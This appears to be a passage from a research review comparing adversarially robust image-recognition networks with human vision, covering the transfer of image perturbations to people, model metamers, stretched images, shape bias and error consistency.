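| Elsayed and colleagues | Ten standard networks | Up to 32 | More errors, but only with brief viewing |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | Several networks | Up to 2 | Predicted choice on 52% of trials (chance 50%) |
| Yuan and colleagues | Standard network fitted to monkey neurons | About 28 | 64% of altered human faces judged to be monkeys |
| Gaziv and colleagues | Robust network | About 20 | Chosen category on about 60% of trials (chance 11%) |

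Gaziv's experiment supports Guo's first explanation, that primate object recognition is less robust than it seems, but a difference between neurons and behaviour remains. The team estimated that people began to choose the target category more than 10% of the time at a budget of about 9, whereas changes of 2.5 to 4 were enough to overturn the preferences of IT sites. This comparison between people's answers and a monkey's neurons is rough, but the difference is what one would expect if decisions depend on many neurons.

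It is also debatable whether people who call the altered dog a crab are making a mistake. Guo and colleagues point out that with a budget above 20, anyone can fool people without a model of vision, by pasting another object into the picture. Tramèr's pineapple, which replaced a goldfinch, needed a budget of only 19. At a budget of 30, the picture may contain enough of a crab that "crab" is a fair answer. This weakens the claim that people share a hidden flaw with networks. The comparison between the models still holds, because the robust network could be used to find changes that make a photograph look like a crab to people, and the standard network could not.

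### Making objects easier to recognize

If a robust network can find the features that suggest the wrong category, it should also be able to strengthen those of the right one. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *L-WISE* by adjusting photographs to raise a robust ResNet-50's score for the correct label. People saw each animal picture for 17 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories. Their accuracy rose from 75% with the original pictures to 84% with pictures changed by 20 in ℓ2 norm. Three ordinary tools for improving contrast and lighting had no significant effect on accuracy, although they changed the pictures more.

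The network's score for the correct label also helped predict which unaltered pictures people would get wrong. Given one correct and one incorrect human answer, the score was higher for the picture answered correctly about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is better than earlier measures of difficulty, but it leaves much of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

Talbot and colleagues then used the network to teach people unfamiliar categories: four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, and healthy or precancerous colon tissue. Learners started with easy, enhanced pictures, which gradually became harder and less enhanced. The final test used ordinary pictures. The table shows average test accuracy for the two tasks where the team also tested parts of the method separately.

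| Training pictures | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced, with enhancement fading over time | 58% | 45% |
| Easier pictures, in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| Both enhancement and easy-to-hard selection | 60% | 47% |

Guessing would give 25% in both tasks. The full method increased people's margin above chance by 58% for moths, 72% for skin lesions and 33% for colon tissue, and shortened training by 20% to 23%. The test pictures were unaltered, so the learners must have picked up something that also helps with ordinary pictures. For instance, one moth species has a spot on each wing, which the network enlarged.

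Enhancing pictures worked about as well as showing easier ones, and combining the two did not significantly improve accuracy over either alone. So some of the benefit may come from clearer examples rather than from a special match between the network and human vision. The learning experiments also had no group that was shown pictures from a standard network, so we can't tell how much robust training contributed. Strong enhancement can hide real variety too. It made harmless moles all start to look like smooth, uniform blobs, which would prepare medical students poorly.

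### Shared features or partial overlap?

Image changes designed using robust networks also affect people, which is good evidence that the networks and people share some features, though the overlap is partial. The changes could push people towards a particular one of several categories, and could also make the right answer easier to see, so they did more than damage the image. In Gaziv's experiments, the changes typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as those of a second, separately trained robust network. Four times in ten, people did not choose the target category.

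Researchers can also start from a robust network's mistakes and measure how many of them people share. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked a highly robust network on the 10,000 small test images of CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and fooled it on 2,629. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can classify images, labelled these 2,629 attacked images. For 1,902 of them, or 72%, either at least two of the four gave the original label or one of the people gave it with high confidence. The remaining 727 no longer fitted their labels. On 39% of those, roughly 280 images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

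People and the network shared some errors, but people could still recognize the original object in most of the images that fooled the network. The sample was only three people, all of whom worked on the project. Still, the figures show that a count of successful attacks can mislead, because some changes that fool a robust network also fool people, but many do not.

Transfer experiments also test only changes to which the network is sensitive. If people respond to a feature that the network ignores, PGD will never find it, because PGD follows the network's gradient. For example, people saw a new digit in Tramèr's altered images, but robust networks kept giving the old answer. Reznik and colleagues used synthetic images designed to make robust networks disagree, and found that the networks predicted people's choices better than chance but less well than other people did.

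## Images that match the original inside a model

Model metamers are synthetic images that produce nearly the same activations as a natural image at a chosen stage of a model. Researchers use them to find image changes that the model is insensitive to. People recognize metamers from robust networks much more often than those from standard networks. In a newer test that explores more of these changes, this advantage shrinks in deep layers.

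### The logic of the test

The word "metamer" comes from research on colour vision. A yellow light and the right mixture of red and green light are physically different, but they look identical because each of the eye's three kinds of cone responds the same way to both. Later parts of the visual system can't recover a difference that the cones don't register.

Networks lose information in the same way. Suppose a layer has two units that read an image of three pixels:

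a₁ = x₁ + x₂

a₂ = x₃

The images (0.2, 0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.5) both give activations of 0.8 and 0.5. Every later layer receives the same input for both, so the network must give them the same label.

Any system that recognizes objects has to ignore some differences, such as a dog's pose or the direction of the light. If a network ignores only differences that people also ignore when they name an object, all its metamers of a dog photograph should still look like a dog. If some of them look like static, the network has discarded information that people need to recognize the dog.

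Passing the metamer test is a different requirement from robustness. A network that labeled every image "dog" would be robust to any small change to a photograph of a dog, but any image could be a metamer of that photograph. Passing the metamer test isn't enough to make a good model either, because a layer that copied the pixels unchanged would pass perfectly without recognizing anything.

*Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019) applied the test to networks trained on images and on speech. People could recognize metamers from early layers but not from deep ones. Other networks also stopped recognizing the metamers at roughly the same depth. A larger study, *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), then tested whether adversarial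 training helps.

### How to make a metamer

Engstrom and colleagues had rebuilt images from a robust network's activations in much the same way, but they judged the results by looking at examples. Feather's team added strict checks on the match and controlled experiments with people. They made each metamer as follows:

1. They ran a photograph through the network and recorded the activations A at one stage.
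2. They started a new image as nearly uniform grey with faint random noise, so that it would not favour any object.
3. They ran the new image through the network, recorded its activations A′ and computed the mismatch:

   ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

4. They kept the network's weights fixed and moved the pixels a small step in the direction that reduced the mismatch.
5. They repeated the last two steps 24,000 times. A step could be no longer than 1 in ℓ2 norm at first, and they halved this limit every 3,000 steps.

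The match is never exact, so an image could be unrecognizable because the search had failed. To guard against this, the team compared each match with a million random pairs of training images. They kept a metamer only if it matched better than expected by chance on three measures and the network put it in the same category as the photograph. Among the metamers that passed, the quality of the match did not predict how recognizable they were.

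The check applies to the chosen stage, and a metamer that matches the original there also matches it at all later stages. Earlier stages can still differ, so metamers from deep stages can look the least like the original.

Feather and colleagues tested whether people put a metamer in the same category as the original photograph. Colour research tests whether two lights look identical, but that would be too strict for these networks, because people can notice a small difference in a dog's fur that doesn't affect its category.

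### Standard networks fail at deep stages

The team used 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. Each participant saw a photograph only once, either unaltered or as a metamer from one stage of one network. The image appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern for another 300, and the participant then clicked on one of 16 icons. The 12 experiments had 270 participants in total, about 20 in each. In an earlier laboratory version, people named 89% of the natural images correctly, while guessing would give about 6%.

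People's accuracy on metamers from five standard networks fell steadily from stage to stage and was near chance for the last stages. Many of the metamers from late stages looked like noise, and the team found no reliable pattern in people's wrong answers. The networks still put the metamers in the right categories, as intended.

At the time of the experiment, four of the five networks ranked first, second, fourth and eleventh on a benchmark of how well networks predict neural responses. Five more networks trained on larger datasets failed in the same way. So did networks trained without category labels, and networks trained on images with altered textures, which makes them rely more on shape.

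### The gain from adversarial training

Feather and colleagues then tested five robust networks, including ResNet-50s trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 and with ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. People recognized each robust network's metamers significantly more often than those from a standard network of the same design.

One experiment compared two versions of AlexNet, one trained on images with adversarial changes (an ℓ2 budget of 1) and the other on images with random changes of the same size. Metamers from the final stage of the adversarially trained version were about as recognizable as metamers from the third convolutional layer of the other version. The other version's final-stage metamers were recognized no better than chance.

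In this comparison, random changes to the training images did not help as much as adversarial ones, for either AlexNet or ResNet-50. This rules out the explanation that networks only needed to see more varied or noisier images in training. Random noise helped in the film experiments, but that noise was strong enough to destroy much of the network's accuracy, while Feather's random changes were no larger than the adversarial ones.

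Another possibility is that metamers from robust networks are easier to recognize only because they are smoother, since standard networks may have too many units tuned to fine detail. The team tested this by penalizing sharp differences between neighbouring pixels while making metamers from a standard AlexNet. The smoother metamers were easier to recognize, but still harder than those from a robust AlexNet. The penalty also tended to make their activations match those of the original image less closely.

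People still recognized late-stage metamers from every robust network less often than natural images. The true gap may be larger than the measured one, because people can often pick the right icon from 16 when they can make out only a rough outline. Adversarial training therefore removes only part of the difference between networks and people.

Adversarial training also helped networks that recognize spoken words, generally making their metamers easier for people to understand. It helped more when the attack altered an internal representation that imitates the ear's output than when it altered the raw sound. Attacking pixels, the usual practice, may therefore not be the best way to make a vision network more human-like either, though the team didn't test this.

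### More robustness does not mean better metamers

If robustness itself caused the gain, the most robust networks should have the most recognizable metamers. Feather and colleagues tested this by correlating several measures of robustness with how well people recognized metamers from the final stage.

| Measure of robustness | Networks | Correlation with human recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 26 networks, standard and robust | 0.73 |
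| Accuracy under attack | 25 adversarially trained networks | 0.31 (not significant) |
| Accuracy on corrupted photographs | 26 networks, standard and robust | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Accuracy on unusual images such as line drawings | 26 networks, standard and robust | −0.17 (not significant) |

The correlation of 0.73 comes mostly from the difference between the adversarially trained networks and all the others. Among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not reliably have more recognizable metamers. With only 25 networks, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.6, so a moderate link could still exist. But robustness is a poor guide to which of two robust networks will have the more recognizable metamers.

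The team also compared two versions of AlexNet made more robust by design changes instead of adversarial training. One was a VOneNet, whose first stage imitates V1. The other avoided aliasing, an error that occurs when a network shrinks an image without smoothing it first.

Aliasing can create bad metamers. Suppose one row of values alternates between 0 and 1, while another is all zeros. If a layer shrinks each row by keeping every second value, both can become a row of zeros. A striped patch and a black patch are then metamers, although no person would confuse them. If the layer averages neighbouring values before shrinking, the stripes become 0.5 and the black patch stays at 0.

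The two versions were about equally robust, and both were more robust than an ordinary AlexNet. But people recognized metamers from the version with reduced aliasing much more often. The improvement was mainly at the middle stages, with little at the final stage, so reducing aliasing addresses only one kind of information loss.

Feather and colleagues concluded that adversarial training makes metamers more recognizable, but not because it makes models robust. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the straightening of natural films.

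The networks that best predicted brain activity weren't reliably the ones with the most recognizable metamers either. For each area of the ventral stream, the team took the stage of each network that best predicted the neurons' responses and compared its Brain-Score with how well people recognized its metamers. The correlations were modest for V4 and IT, and none was significant after correction for testing several areas. Noise alone can't explain this, because the noise ceiling for the correlation in IT was 0.92. As in the experiments that drove neurons, synthetic images revealed differences between networks that ordinary photographs did not.

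### Each network has its own blind spots

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. The other networks generally failed to recognize metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50, but recognized those from robust ResNet-50s more often. Across 219 network stages, the metamers that other networks recognized were largely the same as those that people recognized.

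Part of this agreement between people and networks is unsurprising, because metamers from early stages closely resemble the original photographs. Both recognize these metamers, and both do worse as the stages get deeper. But the agreement also appears across different kinds of training, since adversarial training made metamers more recognizable both to people and to other networks.

The team thinks a standard network ignores many differences that people and other networks detect. Adversarial training removes some of these individual blind spots. If it had given networks new blind spots, other networks would not have recognized the metamers better. Robust networks still have some individual failures, since they disagree with one another on Reznik's synthetic images.

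If blind spots differ between networks, matching several networks at once should avoid many of them. Take the earlier example of three pixels and add a second network with these units:

b₁ = x₁ + x₃

b₂ = x₂

The second network's activations are 0.7 and 0.6 for the original image (0.2, 0.6, 0.5), but 1.0 and 0.3 for the first network's metamer (0.5, 0.3, 0.5), so that image is not a metamer for the second network. No other image matches the original in both networks.

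In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) adjusted an image for ten steps to match the original inside one network, then for ten steps to match it inside the next, and kept cycling through the networks for 40,000 steps. With four standard convolutional networks, including AlexNet and two ResNets, the late-stage metamers were recognizable even though none of the networks had robust training. Metamers from a group of robust convolutional networks were also recognizable, and they looked clear and natural.

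This supports the idea that standard networks share useful features, which are obscured by blind spots specific to each network. But as the three-pixel example shows, each additional network limits how far an image can depart from the original, so metamers should become more recognizable even if the networks have little in common. These extra constraints can't fully explain the result, because a group of four standard transformers did not produce recognizable metamers. Lukas and colleagues also scored recognition with other networks and image-quality measures instead of asking people. Those networks usually agree with people about metamers, but the study can't show whether people would find these particular images as clear.

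People might also have individual blind spots. If so, these would be a normal feature of recognition rather than evidence that networks differ from people. Feather and colleagues doubt this because adversarial training and reduced aliasing both removed some of the networks' blind spots, which shows that a recognition system can do without them. Researchers can't settle the question by making metamers for a particular person in the same way, because the method needs gradients through the system being tested. A newer method, *MAME*, guides the search with feedback from people instead.

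The remaining gap may come from the networks' training task. The brain may keep information about a dog's pose and the lighting but represent it separately from the dog's identity, which would let people name the dog in any pose. Training only to name objects does little to make a network preserve other information, and adversarial training doesn't change that task.

### A comparison with peripheral vision

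People also lose visual information, especially away from the point where they are looking. At the edge of vision, a letter that is easy to read alone becomes hard to identify when other letters surround it. One explanation is that the visual system summarizes the textures in each region of peripheral vision instead of recording the exact position of every detail. In *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, Harrington and Deza (2022) tested whether a robust network loses information in a similar way.

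The study compared texforms with images synthesized from two ResNet-50s, one standard and one robust, both trained to sort images into nine animal categories. Each synthesized image matched a photograph in its network's second-to-last layer. Texforms come from an existing model of peripheral vision, and they keep the rough layout of a photograph and the texture in each region but scramble the details.

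Twelve people did two tasks while looking at the centre of the screen. In one, they saw three images away from the centre, one after another for 100 milliseconds each, and picked the odd one out. In the other, they saw an image at the centre and then chose which of two images further out matched it. These tasks are closer to the traditional metamer test than Feather's because they measure whether people can tell two images apart.

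With the standard network, people could almost always distinguish a synthesized image from the original but could hardly ever distinguish two images synthesized from the same photograph. Neither result changed much with distance from the centre, as one would expect if the synthesized images all look like noise.

People found it harder to tell the robust network's images from the originals as the images moved away from the centre of vision. Slightly beyond 30 degrees, they were close to guessing in both tasks. Their performance with texforms fell in much the same way. Harrington and Deza concluded that the robust network captures some of what peripheral vision does, about as well as an established model made for that purpose.

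The comparison with the standard network is convincing, but the similarity to texforms is weaker evidence. Before the experiment, Harrington and Deza adjusted the texform model so that its images were about as distorted as the robust network's, according to an automatic measure of image quality. They did not adjust the texforms for each distance, so the similar decline wasn't guaranteed. But many distortions, including ordinary blur, are harder to notice at the edge of vision. A test with other distortions of equal strength would show whether the match is specific to robust networks.

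Harrington and Deza also suggest how people could acquire robust vision without anything like adversarial training. As people move their eyes, they see the same object both sharply and in a scrambled, peripheral form. Learning to give both views the same name might act like training on altered images. The idea is plausible, but Harrington and Deza didn't train a network on peripheral views, so their experiments didn't test it.

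### Stretching what a network ignores

A metamer has to match the original image's activations across a whole layer, but a network can also discard differences in those activations later, when it turns them into a label. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, to explore these differences.

The method keeps the response of one unit close to its response to a reference photograph, while pushing the activations in an earlier layer as far from the photograph's as possible. In most of the experiments, the chosen unit was one of the network's outputs, such as its score for "cup". If u(x) is that score and a(x) is the list of activations in the chosen layer, the search has two goals:

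maximize ‖a(x) − a(x_ref)‖

minimize |u(x) − u(x_ref)|

Suppose a layer has two units with activations of 3 and 1, and the score for "cup" is their sum, 4. A metamer must keep the activations at 3 and 1, but Stretch-and-Squeeze only has to keep the score at 4, so it could change them to −6 and 10.

The search doesn't need gradients, so experimenters could in principle use it on real neurons:

1. An image generator turns each of 50 random codes into a picture.
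2. The network processes the pictures, and the program records the score and the layer's activations for each.
3. The program ranks the pictures. A picture goes to the top group if no other picture is at least as good on both goals and better on one.
4. The program uses the best 30% to produce new codes, and repeats the process for up to 500 rounds.

Tausani and colleagues applied this to a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. They stretched the pixels, a middle layer or a deep layer. With the robust network, stretching the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, while stretching the middle layer changed texture and colour. Stretching the deep layer tended to change the viewpoint or produce several copies of the object.

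Twenty-five people then saw the stretched images for 50 milliseconds each, mixed with natural photographs, and chose from 12 categories. On average across the three layers, they recognized the robust network's images much better than the standard network's. The robust network's images were easiest to recognize after stretching the pixels and hardest after stretching the deep layer. The standard network showed the opposite trend, with the most recognizable images coming from the deep layer, so the robust network's advantage was smaller there.

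The stretched images show that the robust network's output units respond strongly to pictures that people find harder to name than natural photographs. The team would have missed this if it had tested only the other images it made, which excited each output unit as strongly as possible. People recognized those from the robust network about as well as natural photographs, which on its own might suggest that the network's categories closely match people's.

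### Why metamers and stretched images give different results

Tausani and colleagues compared the two methods directly by making metamers from the same 120 photographs and the same layers. The table shows how often six other robust networks recognized each kind of image. Random guessing would be correct 8.3% of the time.

| Network and layer | Metamers | Stretched images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, pixels | 98.9% | 22.4% |
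| Standard, middle layer | 88.3% | 25.6% |
| Standard, deep layer | 12.1% | 63.6% |
| Robust, pixels | 98.9% | 93.6% |
| Robust, middle layer | 98.5% | 85.7% |
| Robust, deep layer | 99.0% | 88.8% |

Other networks easily recognized the robust network's metamers at every depth, in line with the gain that Feather and colleagues found. Its stretched images were harder to recognize, though the other networks still recognized most of them. For these networks, stretched images from the middle layer were slightly harder than those from the deep layer, whereas for people those from the deep layer were hardest.

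The methods differ in how far they let the activations move. In the robust network's deep layer, two photographs of the same category are typically 239 apart. The metamers were only 8 from their originals, and the stretched images were 406 away. The metamers show that the robust network's deep activations contain much of what people need to recognize an object. With the stretched images, the final step from activations to label also assigned an object's label to activations very different from those a photograph of the object produces. These findings are compatible, and Tramèr and colleagues reconciled their results with Engstrom's in a similar way.

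The standard network's score of 12.1% for deep-layer metamers may partly reflect a failed search. By the same distance measure, these metamers were still 357 from their originals, nearly as far apart as two photographs of the same category (385). This objection applies less to Feather's own experiments because her team excluded metamers that failed the checks.

The stretched images aren't perfect matches either. Stretching the pixels of the images that most excited the robust network's units reduced the units' responses by 34% on average. The responses were still about as strong as those to natural pictures of the right category, so the network would probably still assign the images to that category.

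The image generator also affects the results. It was trained on natural images and tends to produce natural-looking pictures, so it keeps out much of the fine noise that makes a standard network's metamers unrecognizable. This could make the standard network look more human-like than it is, which is why Feather's team avoided using such a generator. The generator doesn't explain why the robust network's images became harder to recognize at deeper layers, but the content of those images might. An object seen from an unusual viewpoint, or several overlapping objects, can be hard to make out in 50 milliseconds even when a network should ignore such changes.

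The decline may be specific to ℓ2 training. Tausani and colleagues repeated the test with a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and other ℓ∞-robust networks recognized its stretched images equally well or better as the stretching moved to deeper layers. But no people took part in that test, and networks trained the same way may be insensitive to the same image changes even if people notice them.

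## Shape bias, error patterns and judgements of similarity

Researchers can also compare how robust networks and people classify the same unusual pictures. Robust networks rely on shape much more than standard networks do, and their mistakes are slightly more like people's. But they still recognize line drawings poorly, and they are sensitive to noise over an even wider range of spatial scales than standard networks are.

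### The cue-conflict test

People recognize objects mainly by shape. To test whether networks do too, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures whose shape and texture point to different categories. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the texture of another. One of their pictures has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 classified it as an Indian elephant with 64% confidence, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

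The test has 1,280 pictures from 16 categories. Each combines an object picture and a texture picture that all four networks in the study could already name, so a network that answers "elephant" for a cat with elephant texture was able to recognize the original cat. People viewed the pictures and chose among the categories much as in Feather's metamer experiments, and were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

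Shape bias is the share of choices that follow shape:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

If a network names the shape in 42 pictures out of 100, the texture in 18 and something else in 40, its shape bias is 42/(42 + 18) = 70%, because the measure excludes the 40 other answers.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50 had 22.1%, and the other three networks had between 17.2% and 42.9%. A ResNet-50 reached 81% when trained on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer revealed the category. The preference for texture is therefore not fixed by the architecture. Later work, including *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), also suggests that the training images and the ways researchers alter them influence this preference more than architecture does.

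### Robust networks prefer shape

Adversarial training also raises shape bias, although it wasn't designed to. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared standard versions of three networks with robust versions trained with an ℓ2 perturbation budget of 3.

| Network | Shape bias, standard | Shape bias, robust |
|---|---|---|
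| AlexNet | 26.4% | 65.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 25.1% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% | 70.4% |

The standard AlexNet scored well below the 42.9% that Geirhos's team measured for a network of the same design. Scores can therefore differ by many points between studies, but the gap between standard and robust networks is much larger.

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested five ResNet-50s trained with ℓ2 perturbation budgets of 0, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. Shape bias rose with each increase in budget. The network trained with the largest budget had a higher shape bias than nearly all of the 52 networks in the study, but a lower one than people.

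A different test gives a less regular result. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, restyled test photographs to look like paintings and measured how often networks still classified them correctly, counting only photographs that the network had classified correctly before restyling. The networks were ResNet-18s trained on two smaller photograph collections, Caltech-256 and Tiny ImageNet.

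| Network | Repainted Caltech-256 | Repainted Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.8% | 7.3% |
| Standard, deliberately undertrained | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Robust, ℓ∞ budget 1/255 | 22.1% | 18.3% |
| Robust, ℓ∞ budget 2/255 | 21.9% | 19.3% |
| Robust, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 21.1% | 20.5% |
| Robust, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 19.8% | 18.8% |

Most of the gain comes with the smallest budget, and larger budgets add little or even reduce it. The undertrained network was about as accurate on ordinary photographs as some of the robust networks, so lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the robust networks' advantage. The cue-conflict score depends on whether a network classifies by shape or by texture, since the two indicate different objects. A painting's texture indicates no particular object, so the score on paintings depends on whether the network can still recognize the shape at all.

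Zhang and Zhu also cut photographs into squares and shuffled them, which keeps the texture but destroys the overall shape. Robust networks mostly lost more accuracy than standard ones. Chen and colleagues found the same on ImageNet, where a standard ResNet-50 classified 58.0% of shuffled photographs correctly and a robust one classified 34.5%.

The effect of adversarial training also depends on the kind of attack used. Zhang and Zhu trained one network against attacks that distort an image's geometry instead of adding perturbations to its pixel values. In the other robust networks, maps of the pixels that most affected decisions followed the outlines of objects, but this network's maps looked more like a standard network's.

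### Preferring shape and recognizing it

A higher shape bias doesn't have to mean better recognition of shape. A network that names the shape in 20 pictures out of 100 and the texture in 60 has a shape bias of 25%. If training damages its recognition of textures, so that it names the texture in only 10 pictures, its shape bias rises to 67% even though it recognizes no more shapes than before.

Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, help to rule this out because they report the share of all cue-conflict pictures for which networks named the shape. They also tested the networks on other kinds of altered picture. The table gives some of their results for ResNet-50, alongside human accuracy data from Geirhos's laboratory.

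| Pictures | Standard | Robust, ℓ2 budget 3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict, named by shape | 17.4% | 44.0% | 77.6% |
| Silhouettes | 48.1% | 60.6% | 75.3% |
| Sketches | 61.3% | 59.4% | 91.6% |
| Outlines of edges | 23.8% | 25.6% | 87.1% |
| Blurred | 39.0% | 40.3% | 56.1% |
| Rotated | 73.9% | 63.8% | 84.5% |
| Low contrast | 83.6% | 32.1% | 66.1% |

The robust network classified far more of the cue-conflict pictures by shape, so its higher shape bias isn't just a loss of texture recognition. It also did better on silhouettes, but its accuracy on edge drawings hardly changed, and people were more than three times as accurate on them. These drawings contain almost nothing except shape, so a network that recognised shape as people do should classify them accurately.

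Low contrast is a more serious problem. The standard network was better than people at recognizing low-contrast pictures, while the robust one was much worse, possibly because reducing contrast shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels and adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small differences.

The same pattern appears in transformers. With adversarial training, a small transformer named 46.8% of cue-conflict pictures by shape, up from 25.6%, but its accuracy at low contrast fell from 98.9% to 47.6%. An ℓ∞ budget raised the cue-conflict score about as much as an ℓ2 budget in the convolutional networks.

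Shape bias doesn't by itself protect a network from ordinary image damage. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs had a shape bias of 81% and handled almost every distortion in Geirhos's 2018 study better than a standard ResNet-50. Adversarially robust networks have nearly as much shape bias but don't consistently benefit in this way. Chen and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained versions of networks on 15 common kinds of corruption, using only photographs that both versions had classified correctly before the damage. Adversarial training raised AlexNet's accuracy from 35% to 45%, but lowered GoogLeNet's from 58% to 39% and ResNet-50's from 57% to 49%. In Geirhos's 2021 tests, stronger adversarial training made networks more vulnerable to random image degradations.

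Chen's team also looked for the source of the shape bias inside the networks. Individual units in robust networks were not strongly biased towards either shape or texture. They detected fewer types of feature, mostly simple ones such as colours and textures. In AlexNet, the first layer's filters were smoother and blocked fine noise. The preference for shape therefore seems to come from how the network combines simple features, rather than from units that each detect a whole outline.

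Some researchers dispute the claim that standard CNNs favour texture over shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) revisits the question by suppressing particular features in a controlled way. Cue-conflict images show which of two cues a network follows when they disagree, but not how much it relies on either cue in an ordinary photograph, where they agree.

### Do networks and people make the same mistakes?

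Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on completely different pictures. Wichmann and Geirhos therefore regard agreement on individual images as a much stricter test of a model than overall accuracy. Error consistency measures this agreement. It counts how often two observers are both right or both wrong about a picture, and corrects for the agreement that their accuracies would produce by chance:

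κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, a person might name 80% of a set of pictures correctly and a network 70%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, so the expected agreement is 62%. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is (0.70 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62) = 0.21. κ is 1 when they fail on exactly the same pictures and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts.

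In their 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, and blurred or noisy pictures. Several people saw the same pictures, so the team could compare people with one another as well as with networks. The table gives the averages for the five ResNet-50s with different training budgets.

| ℓ2 training budget | Error consistency with people (κ) | Accuracy on altered pictures |
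|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.178 | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.203 | 55.1% |
| 1 | 0.224 | 54.7% |
| 3 | 0.239 | 53.0% |
| 5 | 0.240 | 50.1% |

The errors of robust networks were slightly more like people's. A second standard ResNet-50 in the same study, from a different source, scored 0.208, so the difference between the two standard networks was about half the size of the improvement. The gain is probably real, though, because Gavrikov and colleagues also found it in other architectures. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, κ rose from 0.186 to 0.226 for ResNet-18, from 0.192 to 0.240 for a wider ResNet-50 and from 0.195 to 0.241 for the small transformer.

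Shape bias and error consistency both rose, but not always together. Increasing the budget from 3 to 5 raised shape bias again but left κ almost unchanged. Among Gavrikov's robust transformers, the largest named the most cue-conflict pictures by shape, but its κ was 0.227, lower than the medium-sized model's 0.248. Relying more on shape may make some errors more human-like, but these comparisons can't separate its effect from the other effects of adversarial training.

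Other changes to training brought networks at least as close to people. The highest κ in the 2021 study was 0.281, for CLIP, a network trained without adversarial examples on 400 million images and their captions. A ResNet trained on 14 million images scored 0.252. More data didn't always help. Noisy Student, which used 300 million images, was the most accurate network at 82.9% but had a κ of only 0.169. Averaged over all 17 sets, people agreed with each other substantially more than with any of the networks.

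The more accurate networks made errors more like those of humans on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict pictures and blurred pictures, but not on the other 12 sets of pictures.

Different networks often made the same mistakes. On sketches, κ was 0.74 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and 0.67 between ResNet-50 and a transformer. Robust networks made similar mistakes too. Training a ResNet-50 on repainted photographs reduced its agreement with an ordinary ResNet-50 to 0.44, which suggests that the shared mistakes come partly from shared training images. Adversarial training uses slightly altered versions of the same images, which may be why it changes the errors so little.

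### The case against error consistency

Qian and colleagues, who introduced decision variable correlation for monkey recordings, argue that κ doesn't separate agreement from accuracy as well as it should. If the accuracies of two observers differ by d, they must disagree on at least that share of the pictures. The highest κ they can reach is

κ ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

κ can be as high as 0.80 when two accuracies differ by 10 percentage points, but no higher than 0.12 when they differ by 60. People named the edge drawings correctly 87.1% of the time, and the robust ResNet-50 only 25.6%. That 61.5-point difference limits κ to about 0.11, however closely the two agree on which drawings are hard. A low κ on such pictures therefore mostly reflects the network's low accuracy.

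The same problem could in principle produce a false gain for robust networks, if adversarial training brought their accuracy closer to people's. The 2021 results from Geirhos and colleagues give little sign of this. The average squared difference between the network's accuracy and people's was 0.086 for the ResNet-50 with a budget of 0 and 0.087 for the one with a budget of 5, although the second had a clearly higher κ. Closer overall accuracy therefore can't explain the higher κ, though an average over 17 sets could hide changes in opposite directions.

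Decision bias, a tendency to give some answers too often, distorts κ in a different way. Suppose two networks see 160 pictures that are too noisy to recognize, ten from each of 16 categories, and both answer "bird" every time. They are right about the same ten pictures and wrong about the same 150, so κ is 1, although neither has recognized any object. If a person who can't recognize anything either always answers "clock", κ between the person and either network is slightly below zero.

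Qian and colleagues traced much of the high agreement between networks to a bias of this kind. The networks choose among 1,000 ImageNet categories, while people choose among 16, so the usual procedure averages the probabilities of related ImageNet categories to get one of the 16 answers. The team found that this averaging made networks heavily favour some answers on edge drawings. When they fitted a new classifier to choose directly among the 16 categories, agreement between networks fell to a level in line with the team's own measure.

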